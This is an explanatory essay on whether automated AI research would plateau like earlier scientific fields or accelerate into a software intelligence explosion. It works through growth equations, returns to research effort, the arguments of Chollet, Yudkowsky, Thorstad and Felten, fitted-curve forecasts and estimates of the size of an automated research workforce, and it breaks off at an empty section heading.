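# Would automated AI research level off the way scientific fields do?

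## S-shaped growth and the feedback loop in automated research

Automated AI research means using AI systems to do the work of AI researchers, from proposing ideas and writing code to running experiments and interpreting the results. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If AI systems came to do the rest of the work, each generation would help to build the next, and the field's rate of progress would depend on the systems it had already produced. Economists and AI researchers disagree about what would happen then.

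Many scientific fields have grown slowly, then fast, then hardly at all, a pattern that the historian Derek de Solla Price described in the 1960s. Some people infer that automated AI research will level off too. Others argue that automation removes the limits that slowed human fields, so progress would speed up. Still others think automation only moves the limit to another stage of research, which then sets the pace.

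The comparison with older sciences and the idea of a feedback loop are each based on a short equation, and "levelling off" means something different in each.

### Growth towards a ceiling

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst devised the logistic equation in the 1830s to describe populations that run short of food or space:

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/K)

A is a count of something, such as the papers a field publishes each year, and dA/dt is the speed at which that count changes. K is the ceiling on A, in the same units, and g is the growth rate A would have without that ceiling. The term in brackets slows growth as A rises, because it is close to 1 while A is small and falls to 0 as A approaches K.

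Dividing both sides by A gives the relative growth rate, g(1 − A/K), the percentage by which the count grows in a year. An invented field might have a ceiling of 100,000 papers a year and an unhindered growth rate of 10 percent.

| Papers a year | Share of ceiling | Relative growth rate | Yearly increase in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9% | 99 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 9.0% | 900 |
| 50,000 | 50% | 5.0% | 2,500 |
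| 90,000 | 90% | 1.0% | 900 |
| 99,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 99 |

At half the ceiling, the relative growth rate is half of what it was at the start, although the field is adding more papers each year than at any other time. Far below the ceiling, growth barely slows. Starting from 1,000 papers, the field takes 24 years to reach 10,000, when pure exponential growth at 10 percent would have brought it to 11,000. After another 22 years, the field has 50,000 papers, compared with 99,000 under exponential growth.

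With only the first 24 years of data, it would be hard to tell the two curves apart and even harder to locate the ceiling. If the ceiling were ten times higher, the growth rate at 1,000 papers would be 9.99 percent instead of 9.9 percent. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes the equation as exponential growth minus a damping term that starts very small and comes to dominate. The equation doesn't explain where K comes from. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to data has already assumed that a ceiling exists.

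### The production of ideas

Economists who study research usually start from a different equation, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Others have since applied it to particular technologies, among them computer hardware and crops, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, recount. In the notation common in work on AI it reads:

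dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is now the level of a technology, which for AI means software quality. Researchers usually measure this by how much less computation a newer system needs for the same result. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. E is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is.

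The exponent λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, is the percentage by which the rate of progress rises when parallel research effort rises by one percent. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by only 41 percent, because they repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, which economists call "stepping on toes".

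The difficulty parameter, β (beta), describes how much harder further improvement gets as the technology advances. The usual analogy is a pond where people catch the easy fish first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI of discoveries that can be made only once: that removing duplicated text from training data helps, and that there was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

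Dividing by A again gives the relative growth rate, δ · E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is above zero, this rate falls as A rises, and each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the next three take two, four and eight years, and the first ten take 1,023 years in total.

The growth rate keeps falling under this equation, but the equation has no ceiling K. With β equal to 1 and a constant workforce, the technology improves by the same absolute amount every year forever. As Ord notes, diminishing returns of this kind can't stop progress by themselves. A plateau requires some further limit that the equation leaves out.

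Human fields have kept up their pace by adding people. If research effort grows at a steady percentage each year, the technology eventually does too, at r times the growth rate of effort, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. With an r of 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 4 percent a year sustains 2 percent annual growth in the technology. Once the workforce stops growing, the technology's growth rate starts to fall.

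### When AI systems do the research

Suppose that AI systems take over all of AI research and that the stock of compute, meaning computing hardware and its use, stays fixed. Research effort then no longer depends on how many people a field can train and hire. If better software halves the computation that one AI researcher needs, the same hardware can run two. Chan and colleagues therefore set E proportional to A. Putting this into the equation, with a new constant c, gives:

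dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

The relative growth rate is now c · A^(λ−β). As software improves, the workforce grows, which raises the rate through λ, and easy ideas run out, which lowers it through β. If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as the technology advances. If r is below 1, the rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant and growth is exponential.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the arithmetic with a toy example. One AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two systems. Later growth depends on how many more papers each further doubling requires. The values of r in this table follow from the example if parallel work never overlaps (λ = 1).

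| Papers needed for successive doublings | Systems at work | Months per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.125 | about 1.71 |

In every row, ideas get harder to find. In the last row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity; the models stop applying before then, because growth reaches limits that the equation omits.

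Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and software quality takes one month to double when full automation arrives. The following doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software quality still improves roughly thirtyfold within a year. Because such a burst can fade, a year of faster progress would not show that r is above 1.

The self-sustaining case is called a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration of AI progress that comes from better software alone, without more hardware. Tadepalli defines "self-sustaining" to mean that, with compute and the number of human researchers both fixed, the growth rate keeps rising in proportion to the technology's advance, which excludes a temporary spurt. Under full automation, and with E proportional to A, this condition is that r exceeds 1. Whether it does is an empirical question,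 and existing estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Setting E proportional to A is easiest to defend when software improves by needing less compute to run, and harder to defend when the systems become more capable. Tadepalli objects that a model which simply adds up research labour implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues concede that their assumption is questionable for gains in capability, but they argue that this favours acceleration. If a crowd of mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, then a gain in ability is worth more than the equation implies. It also follows that many copies of a mediocre system would be worth less than their number suggests.

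Here, r always means λ/β. Ord instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, the exponent on A under full automation. Both quantities cross 1 when λ equals β, but they otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

### Papers, discoveries and capability

People who say that a science has levelled off may mean that it has stopped adding papers and researchers, that discoveries come no faster than they used to, or that the technology built on the science has stopped improving. These correspond roughly to E, dA/dt and A in the idea production equation. An S-curve in one does not imply an S-curve in another. With a constant workforce and a β of 1, the rate of discovery is flat while the technology improves linearly. With a large β, the number of papers can grow for decades while the technology improves slowly.

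Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, make an inference that this distinction should prevent. They fitted a sum of three logistic curves, one for each historical wave of AI, to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems since 1950. The fit put the current wave's midpoint in 2024 and its ceiling at about 1,665 systems. A single logistic curve fitted to the cumulative number of AI papers on a preprint server had almost the same midpoint. They conclude that the wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental innovation arrives, and that a technological singularity, or runaway growth in machine intelligence, is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

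The curves fit the counts closely, but the ceiling is a number of systems, and each system counts equally whatever it can do. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year while each one improved on the last by a wider margin. The data also end in 2023, when the current wave had, by the fitted parameters, reached only about 42 percent of its supposed ceiling, so most of the bend is extrapolation. Jin and colleagues also fitted logistic curves to the number of internet users and to the transistors on new graphics chips. Those curves bear more directly on what AI progress needs, but they leave out the software improvements that the feedback loop is about.

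*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) shows these quantities diverging within one field, computer science. The researchers analysed 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025 and treated each distinct noun in the abstracts as an idea. They counted an idea as active once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without doing so. The number of active ideas followed logistic curves. Its ceiling rose after AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition network, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Each time, the number later fell back below the new ceiling, and it fell more steeply after the Transformer.

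The field grew throughout, and according to the same paper, each breakthrough design was more capable than the one before. Lu and colleagues interpret the curves as a field using up the variety that its next breakthrough will need, though they consider the period since 2022 too short for a firm conclusion about language models. Their interpretation may be right, but nouns in abstracts measure vocabulary, and a field that settles on a method that works will also use fewer different words.

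The shape of a capability curve depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of winning directly, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Scores with a maximum have to flatten, but as a system's accuracy on some kind of task levels off toward 100 percent, the average time between its mistakes goes to infinity. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing a scale on which exponentially growing research effort should eventually produce exponentially growing A. This makes the equation usable, but it doesn't guarantee that A tracks what people want from the technology. Cunningham and colleagues describe how, if capability had a hard ceiling, the efficiency of AI software could keep accelerating while the systems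 became no more capable.

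## The case that automated AI research will level off

Science already improves itself, because discoveries give later researchers better theories and instruments. A few discoveries, such as the computer, speed up research in every field. The AI researcher François Chollet (2012) argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that if a feedback loop were enough to make self-improving AI explode, science should have exploded too, especially since the number of scientists and their computing power have both grown exponentially. He thinks science has advanced about linearly. In his judgement, physics gained no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, and perhaps slightly less.

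People who see exponential progress usually count papers or patents. In an interview on the *AI Podcast*, François Chollet objected that such counts reflect how many people work in science, which is an input to research rather than a result. He cited work in which Michael Nielsen asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries. According to Chollet, the significance added per unit of time stayed flat in physics, biology and medicine.

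### Chollet's model

Chollet imagined a new field with a finite stock of discoveries, say 100, to explain how exponential resources could yield linear progress. Each discovery's impact and the effort it requires are two separate random numbers from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one after another, each with 100 points of effort, and pick the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for that effort. Over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of impact on average, the second 310 and the third 246.

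Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially from one researcher to the next, so exponentially growing resources produce only linear progress. His numbers decline more slowly than an exponential series, which would go from 801 and 310 to 120. They are closer to a square-root rule, under which four times as many researchers produce twice the total impact. Starting from 801, that rule gives 332 for the second researcher and 255 for the third. The rule follows from his assumption that impact and effort are uniformly random, and it holds until about two-thirds of the stock's total impact is gone. Under this rule, if the number of researchers grows exponentially, total impact also grows exponentially, at half the rate, so the simulation supports diminishing returns but not linear progress.

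The second half of the essay concerns an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself. Its first discovery takes a time T and adds an amount K to its knowledge. Each later discovery adds less than the one before by a constant factor f, so the Nth is worth K/f^N. The AI works faster the more it knows. But because the additions shrink by a constant factor, its total knowledge approaches a fixed amount C, and its speed stops rising too. With s for how strongly knowledge speeds up research, the rate of progress becomes

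C · K · s / (T · f^N)

which falls towards zero as N grows. If f is 2, for example, the tenth discovery takes about as long as the ninth and is worth half as much, or 1/512 of the first. Chollet added that exponentially growing computing resources could keep such an AI's progress linear, or better than linear if they grew fast enough.

The stagnation comes from the constant factor f, which Chollet took from the simulation. If the square-root rule replaces f, total knowledge keeps growing until the stock of discoveries runs low, and an AI whose research speed is proportional to its knowledge would advance linearly on fixed hardware. In the idea production equation, λ is 1, β is 2 and r is 0.5. Chollet's conclusion that there is no explosion still holds in this case, but it depends on what a point of impact means. If each point adds a fixed amount to the AI's abilities, r is below 1, but if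 each point raises its efficiency by a fixed percentage, which is how researchers usually report improvements in algorithms, the same stock of discoveries can produce accelerating growth until it runs out.

Chollet told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog". He acknowledged that he had no data behind its random numbers and that a large enough stock could make progress exponential at first. An infinite stock would make progress proportional to effort. New paradigms also refill the stock, as the transistor did, but he assumed that successive paradigms have diminishing impact too.

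### Bottlenecks, and Yudkowsky's reply

His later argument relies less on a finite stock. In the AI Podcast interview, he agreed that any problem-solving process can be accelerated, but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He compared this to a vehicle whose engine pushes harder the faster it accelerates. Air resistance soon caps its speed, and without air, some other limit would. In science, larger communities spend more time on communication, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment.

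Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered a 2017 essay in which Chollet had made the same case. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he broadly accepted that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blamed human institutions and the inability of brains to copy knowledge from one another, which means every newborn has to start from nothing. AI systems wouldn't have the second problem. Of the frictions Chollet listed, the cost of experiments applies to them most directly, since AI experiments need compute.

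Yudkowsky also offered counterexamples. One was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate the game exactly and immediately determine who has won. He also noted that world GDP has grown exponentially because people deliberately work around bottlenecks. This refutes the claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially, but the world economy has also had ever more workers and capital, so its growth is weak evidence about a loop that runs on fixed hardware.

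In the same reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers did not, and guessed that progress might go 50 times faster instead of 1,000. If extra speed counts like extra researchers, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. This guess illustrates how a bottleneck can waste most of an increase in effort and still leave a very large gain. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a ceiling can be too high to keep anyone safe, since a supernova's temperature is finite but a fireproof suit would not protect anyone from it.

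Chollet himself gave a reason to doubt that the history of science applies to automated AI research. In the AI Podcast interview, he suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because the community expects linear progress. If that's right, the linear progress reflects how much societies have chosen to spend, and we can't infer from it what would happen when AI research produces more AI researchers.

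### Harder problems for any researcher

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that AI researchers might avoid some human limits, such as the difficulty of mastering a growing body of knowledge. He thinks this would make little difference, because running out of easy discoveries is "a feature of problems, not agents", so even a better researcher would be left with only the hard ones. He cites drug development, where approvals per billion dollars of research spending fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that even a small loss of productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

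The difficulty of research does compound, but so does the growth of the workforce. Suppose AI software becomes a thousand times better and λ is 0.6. If β is 0.2, the growing difficulty divides the growth rate by 4 while the larger workforce multiplies it by 63, so growth ends up about 16 times faster. If β is 0.8, difficulty divides the rate by 251, and growth ends up about four times slower. Thorstad's argument establishes that β is above zero, but to show that progress slows under full automation, he would need to show that β exceeds λ.

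The same gap weakens a blunter argument from From the New World. *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* argues that because every research field in history has reached diminishing returns, the chance of near-infinite improvement within weeks must be far below 0.01 percent. Many fields build their own tools, from microscopes to particle accelerators, but none has been able to produce more researchers by running better software. Although their record is good evidence about β, it shows little about what happens when research effort grows along with the technology.

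Thorstad has a strong case against the most extreme predictions, in which the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating for a long time and machines end up several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares such curves to a 1960 model of world population, which fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026. He argues that we would need much stronger evidence than anyone has offered to expect growth to stay on such a path. But he grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a short way beyond current knowledge. *Rebooting the singularity*, which Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote, argues in response that a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis is easier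 to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

### Chess and the choice of scale

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to what goes into it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The computer scientist Edward Felten had made the same argument using chess in early 2018, in posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected score of 64 percent. For over 30 years, their ratings rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and the performance of algorithms grew exponentially.

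Felten considered the possibility that designing AI systems is like playing chess, in that exponentially more intelligence brings only linearly better design. The rate of improvement would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, and intelligence would grow as T log(T), where T is time, which is barely faster than linear growth. He found this plausible from his knowledge of computational complexity, though he said nobody can know. He put the burden of proof on those who expect an intelligence explosion.

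Readers objected, as Ord does, that the same progress is exponential on another scale. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that this is true of any measure that grows linearly. He still preferred Elo, because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points.

Elo is a reasonable scale for ranking chess players, but an AI feedback loop depends on how much research a system gets done, which neither Elo ratings nor the odds of winning measure. At the historical pace of about 50 Elo points a year, a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent doubled every 2.4 years. If those odds are the right model for skill at designing AI, rather than Elo, Felten's conclusion changes in part. He reports that computing power grew by 60 percent a year, so the odds rose roughly as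 compute^0.6. With that relationship in his feedback model, intelligence grows as about T^2.5, where T is time, which is much faster than linear growth but still not an explosion.

The expert ratings of discoveries that Chollet relies on have the same weakness. A flat line shows that each decade's work impressed the experts about equally. That could mean each decade added the same amount of capability, which would be linear growth, or the same percentage, which would be exponential growth.

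Chess has a real ceiling at perfect play, while AI research has no comparably clear end point. CITP gives an estimate of about 3,600 Elo points for a perfect chess player, against about 3,500 for AlphaZero, the strongest program at the time. Felten therefore expected chess ratings to flatten within a few years, whichever scale people used.

### Dates from fitted curves

Jin and colleagues turned the expectation of a plateau into dates. Written out, their sum of logistic curves is:

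L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here L(t) is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems at time t, a₀ is the starting value, aᵢ is the ceiling of wave i, mᵢ is its midpoint, when growth is fastest, and wᵢ sets how gradually it rises and levels off. In the fit, the two earlier waves are far smaller than the current one, with ceilings of 15 and 63 systems and midpoints in 1957 and 1993. Jin and colleagues count a wave as over two standard deviations after its midpoint. The current wave has its midpoint in 2024, so it ends in 2040, at 97 percent of its ceiling. The separate fit to AI papers ends in 2036, which is why the range is given as 2035 to 2040.

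Most of the forecast's precision comes from the formula chosen. The log-periodic power law fitted almost as well, explaining 99.95 percent of the variation compared with 99.96 percent for the forecast's formula. Physicists devised it to model financial bubbles, and in its usual form growth accelerates towards a critical date. The ceiling is also unstable, which is common with estimates from early data. When Jin and colleagues fitted separate curves to systems from universities, companies and collaborations between the two, the ceilings for the current wave added up to about 1,190 systems instead of 1,665.

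A count of systems could not have tested the forecast by now either, because the fitted curve is still near its peak. According to the curve, AI developers would add about 93 well-known systems in 2026, compared with 96 a year at the peak. Jin and colleagues also expect a fundamental innovation to overturn their forecast eventually, since each earlier wave began before the previous one had ended.

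*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes a newer forecast using time horizons, a measure of AI models' ability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that it completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates these horizons and found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper fits an S-curve to the horizons of the 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and estimates that growth had already passed its fastest point, on 6 June 2025.

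Much of the disagreement again comes from the choice of scale. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a given percentage error counts equally for early and late models. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself for this curve, so the latest models, with their long horizons, dominate the result. They then tried a model in which a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The fitted midpoints were November 2024 and June 2026. A product of several S-curves can look exponential until the last component levels off, so past exponential growth doesn't rule out a coming plateau. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and leave open whether another breakthrough will come.

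An S-curve grows fastest at its midpoint, which is half its ceiling, so if growth in time horizons had peaked in June 2025, they could have doubled at most once more. METR has since measured time horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measurements of such long horizons are very uncertain, but the increase between these two models alone was more than the one doubling the fitted curve allowed. The two-part model is harder to dismiss because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

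Other evidence from 2026 also points away from a slowdown. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. Progress could still level off eventually, but a year of faster progress counts against the idea that AI capabilities were growing fastest in 2024 or mid-2025.

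Naam (2026) was still defending this position in September, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* presents a version that doesn't depend on a fitted ceiling or a linear history of science. On this version, an explosion requires that the self-improvement loop run without outside help, that each generation bring a larger improvement than the last, and that friction not cancel the gains. The essay predicts that friction will prevent an explosion, so progress will look more linear than exponential in retrospect. Chollet and Thorstad give good reasons to expect such friction, and they are right that feedback alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. But their arguments don't establish whether difficulty grows faster than the automated workforce. Even if it does, growth would slow but not necessarily stop, and none of these arguments identifies a ceiling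 on what AI research can achieve.

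## The case that automated AI research will accelerate

I. J. Good (1965) argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities. He argued that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

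Good didn't discuss whether each new machine would be harder to design than the one before. People who make the argument today accept that each would be harder, and compare the growing difficulty with the growing supply of researchers.

### Research that produces researchers

When humans do the research, a field's discoveries barely affect its supply of researchers. Training a scientist takes decades, and a breakthrough in physics doesn't create more physicists. As problems get harder, a field needs more researchers than it can find, and it slows down. Automated AI research produces AI that can itself do research, so each success adds to the supply of research labour.

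Earlier technologies also had feedback loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. But Chan and colleagues think AI may take over more of the work than earlier technologies did. If AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each software improvement speeds up more of the work that produces the next one.

A hypothetical field shows how much the supply of researchers matters. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the technology would take a year to double for the first time with a constant workforce. The workforces in this table start at the same size and face the same increase in difficulty.

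| Workforce | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 12 months | 23 years | 75 years |
| Grows 7% a year | 12 months | 6 years | 34 years |
| Grows in proportion to the technology | 10 months | 5 months | 6 years |

To keep doubling its technology every year, a human field with these parameters would need 78 percent more researchers each year. The number of researchers in the United States grew 100-fold over seven decades, according to Chan and colleagues, which is about 7 percent a year.

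The acceleration in the last row follows from the numbers chosen for the example, which give an r of 1.2. With a β of 0.8, r would be 0.75 and the automated field would slow down. Even then, its ten doublings would take 16 years, compared with 344 for a constant workforce. An automated field would therefore progress much faster than a human one whether r is above or below 1, as long as nothing else holds it back.

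Chan and colleagues estimate that an automated workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years at the current pace of efficiency improvements. They base this on the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance, which has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software had caused the entire decline, a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and just over two years. Cheaper hardware caused some of it, so the increase would take longer. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a 100-fold increase would take a little over three years.

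### The size of the first automated workforce

On this argument, research effort would also jump sharply as soon as AI systems can do all of the work. Training a leading AI system takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has finished training can run a great many copies on the same hardware. In early 2025, Forethought estimated that a developer could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second, and expected that number to reach many millions within a few years.

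Chan and colleagues calculate the effective research workforce from tokens, the word fragments that language models process. OpenAI alone has enough compute for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5·10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher-day. Dividing the two gives:

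10^13 / (5·10^5) = 2·10^7

This is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies currently employ thousands of researchers.

The calculation follows a method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025). The result depends heavily on how tokens are converted into working days. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day, which equals the output of 80 million workers if a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours. Converting by the number of tokens that OpenAI's GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length gives between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a rough estimate for the human brain gives only 100,000. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence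 interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and applied this figure only to tasks that AI systems could already do. By Epoch AI's count, even 100,000 would be about ten times the combined staff of the leading AI companies.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. Recent models perform much better when they use more compute on each problem, so the first systems to match human experts may need a lot of it. Forethought considers a case in which a system takes thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, so ten million systems would do the work of only a few thousand people.

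A 1,000-fold overhead would reduce Chan and colleagues' 20 million researchers to 20,000, about twice the leading companies' staff. If efficiency kept doubling every six months, removing that overhead would take five years. The automated researchers would presumably shorten this, but the initial jump would become a gradual increase. The token figure may also be too low because it measures what the models used in a working day rather than what they would need to match an expert's output. OpenAI also needs much of this compute to serve its customers.

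Forethought suggests that full automation might immediately cut the doubling time for software efficiency from six months to one or two, making progress three to six times faster. This guess is fairly modest. If the workforce were a thousand times larger, the speedup would require a λ of only 0.16 to 0.26, so the guess could hold even if most of the added labour were wasted.

### If slower researchers would slow progress

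Chan and colleagues also argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This suggests that adding researchers or speeding them up could greatly accelerate progress.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more detailed version of this thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. It compares imaginary companies that differ in labour but have the same total compute, equal to 10 million of Nvidia's H100 chips running for a year.

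| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Their quality | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Median at a leading AI company | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Similar to leading AI companies | 10 million |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | World's 100 best | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp represents AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people and so do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects a speed-up of at least tenfold, and his best guess is twentyfold. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp only slightly faster, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

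In the idea production equation, the two steps are symmetrical because λ is constant. If λ is 0.6, cutting the workforce to a tenth makes progress four times slower, and multiplying it by ten makes progress four times faster. But Greenblatt and Lifland allow λ to fall from 0.7 for the smaller step to 0.3 for the larger one, by giving SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp.

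If research needs labour and compute in some balance, cutting labour could slow progress much more than adding labour would speed it up. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of the water would produce much less, but a hundred times the water would hardly help. For example, if labour and compute are both 1 today and progress is their harmonic mean, cutting labour to a tenth makes progress 5.5 times slower, while multiplying it by ten makes progress only 1.8 times faster. No amount of extra labour alone could more than double it. In this example, we should expect SlowCorp to struggle, but that doesn't mean we should expect much from AutomatedCorp.

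Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that current AI companies happen to be near such a limit. The compute available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and the field has kept making progress throughout. They also imagine aliens who have as much compute as we do, but who think 50 times more slowly and whose researchers are no better than our median ones. To these aliens, one of our AI companies would look much like AutomatedCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that our faster researchers wouldn't help, so we should hesitate to conclude the same about AI.

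The alien example is a good argument against assuming that human researchers are already as fast as is useful. But the aliens' situation resembles ours only if we know nothing about whether labour or compute is scarcer today. In the harmonic-mean example, the aliens would be short of labour, and could find this out by varying their own staff or compute. Greenblatt and Lifland accept that experiments of this kind could break the symmetry, though they don't trust anyone to settle the matter by reasoning about how AI research works.

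A reader raised another problem in the 2025 LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, which nobody has developed methods for using, and too little time for a normal training run. Part of its slowness therefore comes from a sudden mismatch between its resources and its methods, and AutomatedCorp wouldn't gain a corresponding advantage from having the numbers reversed. A company that had always worked with so little labour would have automated more of its experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day. The reader still expected such a company to be slower than today's companies, but couldn't say by how much.

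This objection weakens the tenfold guess, but there is still reason to expect some acceleration. The thought experiment also covers only the initial speed-up, which could fade. Greenblatt and Lifland think a multiplier above 20 would still bring at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, because only very steeply diminishing returns would prevent it.

### Diminishing returns in the argument

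People who expect acceleration already account for diminishing returns through β and λ in the idea production equation. Evidence that research has become harder in other fields therefore doesn't add a factor that the equation is missing.

Forethought also gives a reason to expect research to get harder in roughly this way. Suppose a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over orders of magnitude, and as many problems take 10 to 100 hours as take 100 to 1,000 hours. Each tenfold increase in total effort then solves about the same number of new problems. If every solution improves the software by some percentage, each tenfold increase in effort multiplies software quality by about the same factor.

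Forethought supports this pattern with evidence from transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen for several decades by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This evidence is indirect because it concerns production rather than research. Forethought also warns that the history of AI could understate β, because researchers have had ever larger computers, and each new scale may have opened up easy ideas that would not be available in a field with fixed hardware.

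Experts can share most of the argument and still disagree about the outcome. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It describes an "explosion" and a "fizzle" as variants of one model, in which AI systems do a growing share of AI research. In the explosion, a productivity gain of perhaps 20 percent grows to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. In the fizzle, automation also advances, but the research produces too little to keep the gains compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early. The workshop participants reached no consensus on which was more likely.

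### A million copies of one model

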